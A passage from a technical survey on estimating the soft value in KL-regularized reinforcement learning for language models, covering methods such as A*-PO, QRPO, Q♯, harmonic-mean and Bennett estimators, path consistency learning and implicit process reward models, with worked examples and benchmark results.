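The training time for A*-PO includes the first stage. A*-PO's lead over REBEL amounts to eight problems, and with the two smaller models it came slightly behind the best competitor (57.8% against 58.0%, and 66.2% against 67.0%). Its savings in time are much clearer than any gain in accuracy. In a test with long answers of up to 16,384 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% on four mathematics competitions after 49 hours of training with A*-PO, and 21.5% after 88 hours with PPO. When a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct, PPO scored higher, with 55.0% against 50.8%.

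Brantley and colleagues also varied how they computed the estimate, using the 3-billion-parameter model. As N rose from 1 to 32, the training reward increased almost steadily, while accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about N = 8. Accuracy also improved when they lowered the first-stage temperature from infinity, where V̂ is the plain mean, to 1/8. They warn that even lower temperatures may give estimates that the trained model cannot reach.

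The experiments, unlike the theory, use two temperatures, 0.5 for estimating the value and 0.001 for the regression, so the first could vary separately. At a success rate of 0.2, V* is 0.412 at the first temperature and 0.998 at the second. With V̂ = 0.412, the regression target for a correct answer is a log ratio of 0.588/0.001 = 588 nats, although no answer to this prompt can become e^588 times as likely. With the value for β = 0.001, the target would be 1.6 nats, a fivefold increase in probability. V̂ therefore works as a baseline, a number subtracted from every reward for the same prompt, and not as the soft value of the second-stage objective.

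A wrong baseline does little harm as long as the current policy generates the answers. An error in V̂ adds the same constant for every answer to a prompt. In the average gradient, this constant is multiplied by the average of ∇ log π over the current policy's answers, which is zero, so the error affects only the gradient's noise. Brantley and colleagues use this cancellation to analyse log-linear policies, a simple class with one weight per feature, and their guarantee for these policies depends on neither N nor v. Larger samples probably helped in the experiments by reducing the noise.

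### Older rollouts and the plain mean

The cancellation fails when an older policy generated the answers. This is common in large training runs, where some machines generate text while others update the model. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) adapts A*-PO to this setting. A copy of the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt and also serves as the reference policy. V̂ is the optimistic formula applied to that group. The copy is updated to the current weights only every L steps. *KARL* (2026) uses the method to train knowledge agents and reuses one batch of rollouts across several training runs with different settings.

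If V̂ is too low, no policy can meet the regression's targets. The target probability of each answer y is π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − V̂)/β), and these probabilities sum to one only if V̂ = V*. In the running example, a group without a correct answer gives V̂ = 0, and the target probabilities then sum to Z = 2.278.

Xu and colleagues compared the optimistic formula with a cruder baseline, the group's mean reward, which Kimi K1.5 and K2 used in training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and used them for 16 successive updates. Training was highly unstable and could collapse with the estimated log Z, but was stable with the mean. Using the mean, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 17.6% and 19.6% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, depending on the temperature, compared with 13.8% for GRPO with equally old rollouts.

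The mean is below V*, so this baseline omits the optimism. Xu and colleagues show that, in the limit of unlimited data, the resulting policy is the exact optimum of an objective that adds a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. This term limits large changes in probability. With a success rate of 0.2 and β = 0.05, one update with the mean reduces the probability of a wrong answer to about 2% of its previous level, while the exact KL-regularized update would reduce it to about a hundred-millionth of that level.

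In the A*-PO experiments, by contrast, the mean did worse than the optimistic formula, probably because A*-PO used fresh answers, for which errors in V̂ cancel on average, and took the logarithm at a moderate temperature, whereas Xu and colleagues used the same temperature in the logarithm as in the regression. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) also favours a low baseline for old rollouts, the group's mean reward minus β. The "pessimism" in its title refers to a trained policy that does not commit exponentially to the highest rewards observed, not to the pessimistic formula.

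### One large sample before training

Cohen and colleagues also estimate each prompt's value once, before training, but from 800 reference answers. With their rewards of 0 and −1 and β = 1/log(100,000), or about 0.087, a pass contributes 1 to the average and a failure contributes 1/100,000. One pass in 800 gives an estimate of −0.58, and no passes give −1. Even 800 answers is a small sample for the hardest problems. If the true pass rate is 1 in 10,000, the soft value is −0.79, but 92% of samples of 800 contain no pass and give an estimate of −1.

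They describe the estimate as "consistent but biased", since the error vanishes only with unlimited samples. For partial answers, they avoided the bias by using the sample average of exp(r/β) over completions, which they interpret as a probability of success. This average is unbiased because it is taken before any logarithm. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, is linear in its target, so noise in the target does not shift the expected loss. For 50,000 trajectories, they estimated these targets from ten reference completions at each of the tokens where the chance of success changed most. Adding the targets to the training data clearly improved results, but adding the same completions as ordinary finished answers did not.

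The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts rose steadily with this method but declined somewhat under PPO. Results improved further when half the training data came from stored answers, including human solutions and the outputs of earlier runs. PPO did better with a single attempt per problem, solving 8.4%, compared with 6.3% for this method with stored answers and 6.0% without them. Training ran about 85% faster than PPO because the machines that generated answers needed new weights less often. All the experiments kept the number of samples at 800, so it is unclear how much the precise estimate contributed. The reference policy also had to stay fixed, a limitation Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because a new one would require new estimates for every prompt.

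### Learning the distribution of rewards

Estimates made separately for each prompt cannot use data from similar problems. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to predict the distribution of the final reward when the reference policy completes a given partial answer, then computes the exponential average from that distribution. For binary rewards, the network outputs a single success probability p, and the average is 1 − p + p·e^(1/β). This avoids taking the logarithm of an average computed directly from a small sample, although errors in a small predicted p still have a large effect on the value.

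The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged. At each step, it multiplies the reference policy's probability for each candidate token by the exponential average predicted for that token, then rescales the products to sum to one. If the predictions are exact, this produces π*. Since the distribution of rewards does not depend on β, the same trained network can be used at every temperature.

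The guided policy writes the beginning of each training answer, and the reference policy, π_ref, takes over at a random point and finishes it. The partial answers then resemble those the network will evaluate in use, while the completions still come from π_ref, as the optimistic formula requires.

An earlier method, CD, guides the model by the reference policy's mean reward. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which this fails. One branch always leads to a reward of 0.1. On the other, the reference policy's reward is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.05. As β falls, CD converges to always choosing the first branch. But at β = 0.1 the second branch has a soft value of 0.70, because a trained policy could choose the successful continuation every time. π* therefore favours the second branch unless π_ref almost never takes it.

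With a 1-billion-parameter predictor guiding 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the results on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, were:

| Model and test | No guidance | CD (KL) | Q♯ (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) |

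The gains in accuracy over CD are only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, but the KL divergence is less than half as large in every row. The same small predictor raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. On validation problems, fitting the distribution instead of training with squared error raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 65.4% to 67.4% on MATH. CD and Q♯ both reached almost perfect accuracy in a path-finding task on star-shaped graphs, so guidance by the mean is sometimes enough.

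Zhou and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments such as text generation, the method approaches the best achievable objective, and does so faster when the coefficient of variation of exp(r/β) (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is small. The square of this coefficient is Var(exp(r/β))/Z², the ratio that also determines the finite-sample bias.

### A reward with a known average

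*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) changes the reward so that Z doesn't have to be estimated. The paper shows that with the original reward, if the reference policy's rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. The optimized policy's mean reward is then 10 standard deviations above the reference policy's. Answers that good dominate the average that defines Z, but they practically never appear in reference rollouts.

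Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward by its quantile, the fraction of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. For continuous rewards, the quantiles of reference answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. The average is then an integral with an exact solution:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1 this gives a soft value of 0.770 for every prompt. The policy then learns by the same kind of regression as in A*-PO, with this constant in place of V̂.

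Sampling noise remains, but it now affects the quantile instead of Z. A quantile estimated from n reference answers is a simple fraction, so the estimate is unbiased, its standard error is at most 1/(2√n), and no exponential magnifies the error. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt. Using more helped when the training answers came from the reference policy. When a stronger model had written the training answers, one to three reference answers were enough, because most of those training answers scored near the top of the reference distribution.

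They trained 225 models with each method. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially passed 20.9% of the test cases for LeetCode programming problems. Training with QRPO raised this to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and 26.1% for REBEL. In general chat evaluations, QRPO was usually among the best methods, though with a Mistral model it sometimes only matched DPO.

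The exact formula requires changing the objective, because quantiles keep the order of the answers to a prompt but discard the distances between their rewards. The optimized policy for the quantile reward roughly imitates picking the best of 1/β + 1 reference answers, or 11 at β = 0.1. The formula also fails for rewards with only a few possible values, for which Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version. In the running example, a wrong answer has quantile 0.8 and a correct one has quantile 1, so the soft value at β = 0.5 is 0.847, while the formula for continuous rewards gives 0.581. The gap between the two quantiles equals the success rate, so the quantile reward favours correct answers less when they are rarer.

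## Estimating the value from optimized-policy rollouts

After training, most of a developer's rollouts come from the trained policy. If that policy is optimal, the pessimistic formula estimates V* from the rewards of those rollouts. The estimate depends heavily on failed rollouts, which training makes rare. The developer can avoid this problem by using log-probabilities, which remove the need for exponentials.

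### Too high on average

With N rollouts from π*, the estimate is −β log((1/N) Σ exp(−r_i/β)). Minus the logarithm is a convex function, so sampling noise raises the expected estimate above V*, whereas it lowers the optimistic formula's estimate. In the running example, with a reference success rate of 0.2 and β = 0.5, the two compare as follows:

| Rollouts N | Optimistic formula, reference rollouts | Pessimistic formula, optimized rollouts | Chance that no optimized rollout fails |
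|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.649 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.330 | 0.480 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.370 | 0.443 | 3% |
| 32 | 0.402 | 0.419 | 0.0001% |
| no limit | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0 |

For large N, the excess is about 0.221/N, which is smaller than the optimistic formula's shortfall of 0.315/N. If a sample contains no failures, the estimate is 1, the highest possible reward.

At β = 0.1 the pessimistic formula does far worse. V* is 0.839, and π* fails only once in about 5,500 rollouts. A sample of 1,000 rollouts has an 83% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimate is 1. One failure lowers the estimate to 0.686, so no sample of this size gives an estimate close to the true value. For either formula, the error depends on the relative variance of the exponentials, which is their variance divided by their squared mean. At β = 0.1 this is 4 for the reference rollouts and about 3,500 for the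 optimized ones. As β decreases further, the relative variance stays almost the same for the reference rollouts but grows roughly as exp(1/β) for the optimized ones.

V* depends on how often the reference policy fails, and a well-trained policy's rewards contain little information about that. If the reference policy succeeded only 2% of the time, V* at β = 0.1 would be 0.609 instead of 0.839. In either case, a hundred rollouts from the optimized policy would usually contain no failures, so the estimate would be 1.

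### The harmonic mean estimator

The pessimistic formula is β times the logarithm of the harmonic mean of exp(r/β), so it is Newton and Raftery's harmonic mean estimator in units of reward. Statisticians have argued about this estimator since it was published in 1994. *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree* (2018) explains that it is appealing because it needs only samples from the posterior, which a single run of a standard sampler provides. According to *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021), Radford Neal pointed out in 1994 that the estimator can fail catastrophically because its variance can be very large or even infinite.

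The relative variance is Z · E_ref[exp(−r/β)] − 1. It is finite if rewards are bounded, but can still be very large, as at β = 0.1. If rewards have no lower bound, it can be infinite, for example when the reference policy's rewards fall short of some maximum by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of β or more.

*Computational methods for Bayesian model choice* (2009) starts its remedy from a more general identity due to Gelfand and Dey. For any distribution φ over answers that π* can produce,

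E_π*[φ(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))] = 1/Z.

Choosing φ = π_ref gives the pessimistic formula. The estimate has finite variance only if φ has lighter tails than π_ref · exp(r/β), but π_ref often has heavier tails. Robert and Wraith therefore proposed a φ that is nonzero only in a region of high posterior probability.

In the running example, φ could be the reference policy restricted to correct answers. Failures then contribute nothing, each correct answer contributes 1/(0.2 × 7.389) = 0.677, and the average is 0.649 × 0.677 = 0.439, which is 1/Z as required. But the calculation uses the reference policy's success rate of 0.2, and anyone who knows that rate can compute V* directly. Statisticians face a similar difficulty because they need the volume of the region they choose. *Approximating evidence via bounded harmonic means* (Naderi, Robert and colleagues, 2025) covers the region with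 non-overlapping ellipsoids, whose volumes have an exact formula. It uses half of the samples to place the ellipsoids and the other half to compute the average. In its tests the variance was lower than with earlier single-ellipsoid methods, but written answers have no comparable geometry.

The ideal choice is φ = π*, because every term in the average then equals 1/Z and the sampling noise disappears. Naderi and colleagues describe a method by McEwen and coauthors that trains a model to approximate this distribution, which takes considerable computation. A language model doesn't need this extra training, because the software that samples an answer also computes its probability.

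### Bounds from both sides

Even a poor estimate can be useful if the direction of its error is known. The optimistic formula on reference rollouts and the pessimistic formula on optimized rollouts bracket V* in expectation, as the table above shows. Grosse and colleagues also use Markov's inequality to bound the error of individual estimates. The probability that the optimistic estimate is more than bβ above V* is less than e⁻ᵇ, and the same bound applies to the pessimistic estimate being more than bβ below V*. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.3 in either of these directions has a probability below 5%. The bound does not cover errors in the opposite directions, so an optimistic estimate can easily be far too low.

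Grosse and colleagues' method, bidirectional Monte Carlo, narrows the gap between the lower and upper bounds by replacing the single large step between the two distributions with many small ones. It uses annealed importance sampling, which moves a sample through a series of intermediate distributions, like the policies π_λ between π_ref and π*, and multiplies the weights from each step. Running it forwards from the prior gives a lower bound in expectation, and running it backwards from the posterior gives an upper bound. With one sample and perfect mixing at each stage, the expected bounds equal the lower and upper bounds from thermodynamic integration over the same intervals. Grosse and colleagues treat the value as settled once the bounds agree to within about one nat. One nat equals β units of reward, so this standard is strict at β = 0.001 but very loose at β = 0.5, where it covers half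 the range of rewards.

The upper bound requires an exact sample from the posterior. Grosse and colleagues obtain one by drawing parameters from the prior and generating simulated data from them, which makes those parameters an exact posterior sample for that data. They knew of no accurate upper bound for real data. If an approximate sampler misses an important region, the harmonic mean can even underestimate the value. A partly trained policy causes the same problem, which rejection sampling from the reference policy can avoid.

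### Bennett's acceptance ratio

Someone with rollouts from both policies can do better than compare two separate estimates. Bennett's acceptance ratio combines them, and *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations* (2022) describes it as the lowest-variance estimate of a free-energy difference from samples of two states. With equal numbers of rollouts from both policies, the estimate is the number V that solves

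Σ_ref 1/(1 + exp(−(r − V)/β)) = Σ_opt 1/(1 + exp((r − V)/β)),

where the left sum runs over the reference rollouts and the right sum over the optimized ones. If V = V*, each term on the left is the probability that an answer came from the optimized policy, given that it came from one of the two with equal odds. Each term on the right is the probability that it came from the reference policy. The equation therefore balances the probability of a wrong attribution in the two sets. In the running example both averages are 0.397 at V = 0.412. No term can exceed 1, so a single unusual rollout cannot dominate the sum.

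Hahn and Then (2009), in *A characteristic of Bennett's acceptance ratio method*, study how to divide a fixed number of samples between the two sides. They prove that the mean squared error for large samples is a convex function of the share taken from one side, so there is a single best division. Their formulas give these errors for V*/β, to be divided by the total number of rollouts:

| Rewards | Reference only | Optimized only | Half from each |
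|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, β = 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Same prompt, β = 0.1 | 4.0 | 3,524 | 8.0 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 2β | 53.6 | 53.6 | 4.9 |

For the normally distributed rewards, mixing reduces the error elevenfold. *Measuring the convergence of Monte Carlo free energy calculations* (2009) also reports that two-sided estimation is generally a great advantage. But mixing never helps for rewards with only two values. In that case, all the rollouts should come from the policy whose success rate is closer to 50%, according to Hahn and Then's criterion. In the example, this is the optimized policy at β = 0.5 and the reference policy at β = 0.1.

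### Subtracting the log ratio

Bennett's method still assumes that the second set of rollouts comes from exactly π*. Log-probabilities relax this requirement. For an answer y from a policy π, the regularized return is

R_π(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

For the optimized policy it equals V* on every rollout. For any other policy its mean is

E_π[R_π] = V* − β · KL(π‖π*),

by the shortfall equation. A plain average over π's own rollouts is therefore an unbiased estimate of a lower bound on V*, with no logarithm of a noisy average to distort it. Training software usually records this quantity already, since it is the mean reward minus the KL penalty.

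The policies π_λ from the running example show how this compares with the pessimistic formula when the policy is not optimal:

| λ | Success rate | Pessimistic formula | Mean regularized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.095 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 0.215 | 0.350 |
| 0.9 | 60.2% | 0.368 | 0.409 |
| 1 | 64.9% | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| 1.5 | 83.4% | 0.638 | 0.369 |

At λ = 0.9 the pessimistic formula is off by 0.044 and the regularized return by 0.002. Near the optimum, the error of the pessimistic formula is proportional to the distance from λ = 1, while the error of the regularized return comes from a KL divergence and grows with the square of that distance. At λ = 1.5, where the policy has moved too far towards reward, the pessimistic formula overestimates V*, but the mean regularized return stays below it.

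The same quadratic behaviour affects how much data a learner needs. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies a learner that estimates an environment from samples and then computes the best regularized policy. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows in proportion to 1/(ε · max{ε, β}), apart from a term that does not depend on ε. When ε is below β, halving it takes about twice as many samples, rather than the usual four times as many. Liu proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate once ε is small enough.

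The lower bound holds only for the policy's own rollouts. If the log ratio is computed with the policy at λ = 0.5 but the answers come from π*, the average is 0.472, which is above V*. In general, when the answers come from a policy μ, the average is V* + β · (KL(μ‖π) − KL(μ‖π*)).

Identical returns on every rollout do not prove that a policy is optimal either. Suppose a policy gives only correct answers to the example prompt, in the same proportions as the reference policy. Each correct answer is then five times as likely as under the reference policy, so every regularized return is 1 − 0.5 × log 5 = 0.195. This value is less than half of V* because the policy never gives the wrong answers that π* would give 35% of the time.

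### Importance weights in soft Q-learning

If π covers all the answers, averaging the exponentials of its regularized returns closes the gap to V*:

V* = β log E_π[exp(R_π/β)] = β log E_π[(π_ref/π) · exp(r/β)].

The factor π_ref/π is an importance weight. With one rollout, the estimate is the regularized return, and more rollouts raise its expectation towards V*. In the running example, eight rollouts from the policy at λ = 0.5 give an average estimate of 0.404, compared with 0.370 for eight reference rollouts.

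Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, used this kind of estimate in soft Q-learning, a method for training simulated robots. Their objective rewards entropy, or randomness in the choice of action, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. A network Q(s, a) predicts the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows. The soft value of a state is

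V(s) = α log E_q[exp(Q(s, a)/α) / q(a)],

where α is the temperature and the actions come from a distribution q. Robot actions are continuous, so the exact integral over actions is out of reach.

Any q that covers all the actions gives the right answer with unlimited samples. A uniform q is convenient, but Haarnoja and colleagues warn that it can scale poorly when actions have many dimensions, since few random actions then have a high Q. They preferred to sample from the current policy, which is proportional to exp(Q/α). Substituting this policy into the formula makes every weight equal to exp(V/α), so a single action gives the exact value. In practice they had to approximate the policy with a sampling network, so some error remained. The value is also exact only for the current Q, which may be wrong.

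*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the corresponding estimate for language models, using a group of answers from the current policy. It then splits the estimate into the group's mean reward minus its mean log ratio. This difference is the average regularized return, so the split loses some accuracy but removes the exponentials, which can be very noisy for long answers, where the log ratio is a sum over thousands of tokens.

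### Path consistency learning

The equation that makes R constant under π* can also serve as a training target. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived it for sequential problems with an entropy bonus. In a deterministic environment, each step of any trajectory satisfies

V*(s) − γV*(s′) = r(s, a) − τ log π*(a|s),

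where s′ is the next state, τ is the temperature and γ is a discount on later rewards. Adding up the steps, with the discount applied, cancels the values in between, so the equation extends to paths of any length. They also prove the converse: if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and action, both are optimal.

Their algorithm, path consistency learning, trains a policy and a value network together to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The trajectories can come from the current policy or from stored old ones, because the equation holds on every path, even bad ones. As in A*-PO, the target value is V*, which does not change as the policy improves. Nachum and colleagues report clear gains over strong actor-critic and Q-learning baselines on several benchmarks, though they describe those tasks as relatively simple in their follow-up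 paper.

That follow-up, *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017), added a KL penalty relative to an earlier policy, so the log ratio from the regularized return appears in the equation. The earlier policy's weights are a moving average of past network weights. On difficult simulated control tasks, the method improved on TRPO, a widely used trust-region algorithm, in final reward and data efficiency. *Trust-PCL* also sets the penalty coefficient automatically, using the exponential average of rewards over the earlier policy's episodes. This average is Z in the optimistic formula.

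### Use in language-model training

When a language model's whole answer counts as a single action, the equation contains one unknown value per prompt. A*-PO estimates that value from reference rollouts before training begins. The alternative is to determine it from the regularized returns.

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen et al., 2025) introduces AGRO, which trains the policy to reduce the variance of R_π across several answers to the same prompt. AGRO needs neither Z nor a value network, because subtracting the group's average removes the unknown constant. The paper proves that, among policies that can produce the same answers as π_ref, only π* has zero variance. This restriction on which policies are considered excludes the always-correct policy described above.

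When the answers come from the current policy, training changes which answers appear. If the gradient of the variance ignores this effect, it points in the same direction as ordinary policy-gradient training. Including the effect adds a term that pushes the policy away from answers whose returns are far from the average. Tang and colleagues compared both versions on MATH with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using four answers per prompt and β = 0.001. Averaged over only two runs, the version with the extra term improved test performance by 7% over the reference policy, while the version without it and ordinary policy gradient each gained 4%.

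Tang and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of answers from the reference policy. Policy gradient with no KL penalty collapsed after repeated passes over the data. With the penalty, it reached a lower peak than AGRO, and in a small test with exact calculations it did not converge to π* on such data. They acknowledge that AGRO can also become unstable when the answers come from a very different policy.

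*Beyond Normalization* (2026) learns the value of each prompt alongside the policy. Its reference policy is a recent copy of the model, and the copy's success rate on a prompt equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from the copy to the optimal policy. The learned value therefore indicates how hard the prompt currently is for the model, so the method also uses it to concentrate training on the most informative prompts.

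Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, fit β log(π/π_ref) to the reward minus a baseline. In the basic version, the baseline is the average regularized return of the other answers in the group. For the experiments they chose a variant that uses the plain mean reward instead and reweights the answers, because the copy of the model that generated them lagged behind the one in training. They averaged the accuracy of single attempts over six mathematics benchmarks:

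| Model | No training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Advantage Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.8% | 20.6% | 21.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.7% | 38.8% | 38.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6% | 40.2% | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO without its answer-length bias. On five programming benchmarks, the lead over the best competitor was about one percentage point. TBRM, another method derived from path consistency learning, treats the model's raw output scores as soft values. It reached 41.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Do and colleagues could not train it stably on the other models.

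With the same model, their straightforward off-policy version, which keeps the log ratio in the baseline, averaged 41.5%, compared with 43.2% for the variant they chose. The log ratio is unlikely to explain the difference, because the experiments used β = 0.001, and even a KL divergence of 10 nats would change the baseline by only 0.01. At such a low temperature, the mean reward and the mean regularized return are almost equal, so the results provide little evidence about which makes the better baseline.

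## Scoring unfinished answers with an implicit process reward model

AGRO and similar methods use the log ratio between a trained policy and the reference policy to learn from complete answers. Yuan and colleagues use the same ratio to score the steps of an unfinished answer. This gives them a process reward model (PRM) without labels for individual steps.

### Labels for steps and labels for answers

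An outcome reward model scores only finished answers, so it needs one label per answer. A process reward model can show where the reasoning went wrong, but it normally needs a label for every step, and human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically. After each step, it has a language model complete the answer several times and compares the results with the known solution. The step's hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the fraction of completions that are correct. With ten steps and eight completions per step, labelling one answer takes 80 completions.

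Yuan and colleagues avoid these completions by defining the reward of a finished answer as

r_φ(y) = β log(π_φ(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_φ is a language model that starts as a copy of π_ref. Training changes π_φ until r_φ separates correct answers from wrong ones. In the cross-entropy version, σ(r_φ(y)) is the predicted probability that y is correct, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Other versions use pairs of answers, as in DPO.

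Since r_φ is a sum over tokens, it can stop early. For a partial answer a, the prefix sum is

q(a) = β log(π_φ(a)/π_ref(a)).

Yuan and colleagues treat q(a) as the value of the partial answer and the increase in q over a step as that step's reward. They call the result an implicit process reward model.

### Proposition 3.1 and its mirror image

Their Proposition 3.1 states that the prefix sum is the optimistic formula over the reference policy's continuations:

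q(a) = β log E_ref[exp(r_φ/β) | a].

They prove it by induction, working back from the last token. A shorter proof sums over all continuations c at once. Each policy's probability for the finished answer is its probability for a times its probability for c given a, so

E_ref[exp(r_φ/β) | a] = Σ π_ref(c|a) · π_φ(a) π_φ(c|a) / (π_ref(a) π_ref(c|a)) = (π_φ(a)/π_ref(a)) · Σ π_φ(c|a).

The last sum is one. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives q(a).

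The mirror result samples the continuations from π_φ and reverses the sign in the exponent:

E_φ[exp(−r_φ/β) | a] = Σ π_φ(c|a) · π_ref(a) π_ref(c|a) / (π_φ(a) π_φ(c|a)) = π_ref(a)/π_φ(a).

Minus β times the logarithm is again q(a). The prefix sum is therefore also the pessimistic formula over continuations from π_φ.

Both proofs assume only that the two models can produce the same continuations. They hold before, during and after training because π_φ always equals π_ref · exp(r_φ/β). This makes π_φ the optimized policy for its own reward r_φ, with Z = 1.

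Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, state the same pair of formulas for an arbitrary reward. They call one "soft optimism" over the reference policy's paths and the other "soft pessimism" over the optimal policy's paths. They add that a reward model trained together with the policy would have to move gradually from the optimistic formula to the pessimistic one.

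### A two-token example

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first names a method, "factor" or "guess", and the second gives a result, 12 or 15. The reference policy gives every option a probability of one half. π_φ chooses "factor" with probability 0.8 and then 12 with probability 0.9, but after "guess" it has no preference between the results. With β = 0.5 the rewards are:

| Answer | π_ref | π_φ | r_φ |
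|---|---|---|---|
| factor, 12 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.529 |
| factor, 15 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.570 |
| guess, 12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.458 |
| guess, 15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.458 |

The value of the partial answer "factor" is 0.5 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.235. In the optimistic formula the exponentials are 2.88 for 12 and 0.32 for 15. Their average over the reference policy's continuations is 1.6, and 0.5 × log 1.6 = 0.235. In the pessimistic formula they are 0.347 and 3.125, their average over π_φ's continuations is

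0.9 × 0.347 + 0.1 × 3.125 = 0.625,

and −0.5 × log 0.625 = 0.235.

Writing 12 after "factor" adds 0.294 to the score, and writing 15 subtracts 0.805. After "guess", neither result changes the score, because π_φ and π_ref assign the same probabilities there.

### The model's own reward

q is a certainty equivalent of the outcome reward, although Yuan and colleagues call it an "exact expectation". After "factor", q is 0.235, while the expected reward is −0.020 if the reference policy continues and 0.419 if π_φ does. The exact expectation is that of exp(r_φ/β), before the logarithm is taken.

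Both formulas also use r_φ as the reward, rather than correctness. If the right result is 15, every number in the example stays the same and the two formulas still agree, although the model scores the wrong answer higher. The proposition guarantees that partial scores are consistent with the scores of finished answers, but whether either kind of score reflects correctness depends on training.

Even after perfect training, β times the log ratio would equal the optimal advantage r − V*, so the score would be offset from r by V*. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, prove the same for partial answers, with the partial answer's soft value in place of r. On the earlier prompt with a 20% success rate and β = 0.5, a correct answer would score 1 − 0.412 = 0.588. On a prompt that the reference policy solves 90% of the time, a correct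 answer would score only 0.045. The offset cancels when the candidates answer the same prompt, but a fixed threshold across prompts would treat easy and hard problems differently.

The same normalization restricts the cross-entropy version. Because exp(r_φ/β) averages to one over the reference policy's answers, the mean of r_φ over its correct answers is at most β log(1/p), where p is its success rate. At β = 0.05 and p = 0.2 this limit is 0.08, which corresponds to a predicted probability of σ(0.08) ≈ 0.52. The model can give a few answers much higher scores and wrong answers much lower ones, but it cannot give high probabilities to correct answers in general, so its outputs are better suited to ranking than to use as probabilities.

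### Between the mean and the maximum

Proposition 3.2 places q(a) between the mean and the maximum of r_φ over the reference policy's continuations. Yuan and colleagues equate the mean with the soft label and the maximum with the hard label. They argue that soft labels are too low, because a weak policy may fail to complete a good partial answer, and that hard labels are too high, so a value in between could be more accurate.

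The bounds are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because a number between two estimates can be further from the truth than one of them. The paper defines the target as the expected outcome reward. For the reference policy's continuations, that is the mean itself, so q overshoots it whenever the rewards vary. Math-Shepherd's labels also come from checked solutions, while the proposition's bounds come from r_φ.

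The proposition also includes the usual limits, the mean for large β and the maximum for small β. These limits require the rewards to stay fixed as β changes, but r_φ contains β as a factor. For a given π_φ, changing β scales the prefix sum, the mean and the maximum by the same factor. In the example, q lies 46% of the way from the mean to the maximum at every β, and only retraining could change that fraction.

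Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested intermediate values using solutions checked for correctness. They sampled 16 completions per step from the reference policy, applied the optimistic formula to the correctness scores and trained an ordinary PRM on the resulting labels. If two of the 16 completions are correct, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. The optimistic formula gives 0.195 at β = 1, 0.294 at β = 0.5 and 0.861 at β = 1/15.

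A β of 1 or 0.5 worked best on MATH, and 1/15 worked best on the easier GSM8K. Fine-tuning a Mistral model on answers selected by each PRM raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 30.1% with soft labels, 32.0% with hard labels and 32.8% with labels from the optimistic formula. Intermediate labels can therefore help, but the best β depends on the data. These labels came from real completions, so the result supports the optimistic formula more than it supports an implicit PRM.

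Other experiments favour the upper end. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish the correctness of a step from the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A correct step can have a low soft label because the rest of the problem is hard. With three million automatically labelled examples, they found little difference between hard and soft labels. When they kept only the half on which a language-model judge agreed with the automatic labels about where the error was, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones. Requiring more correct completions for a positive label made results worse.

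### Results on MATH

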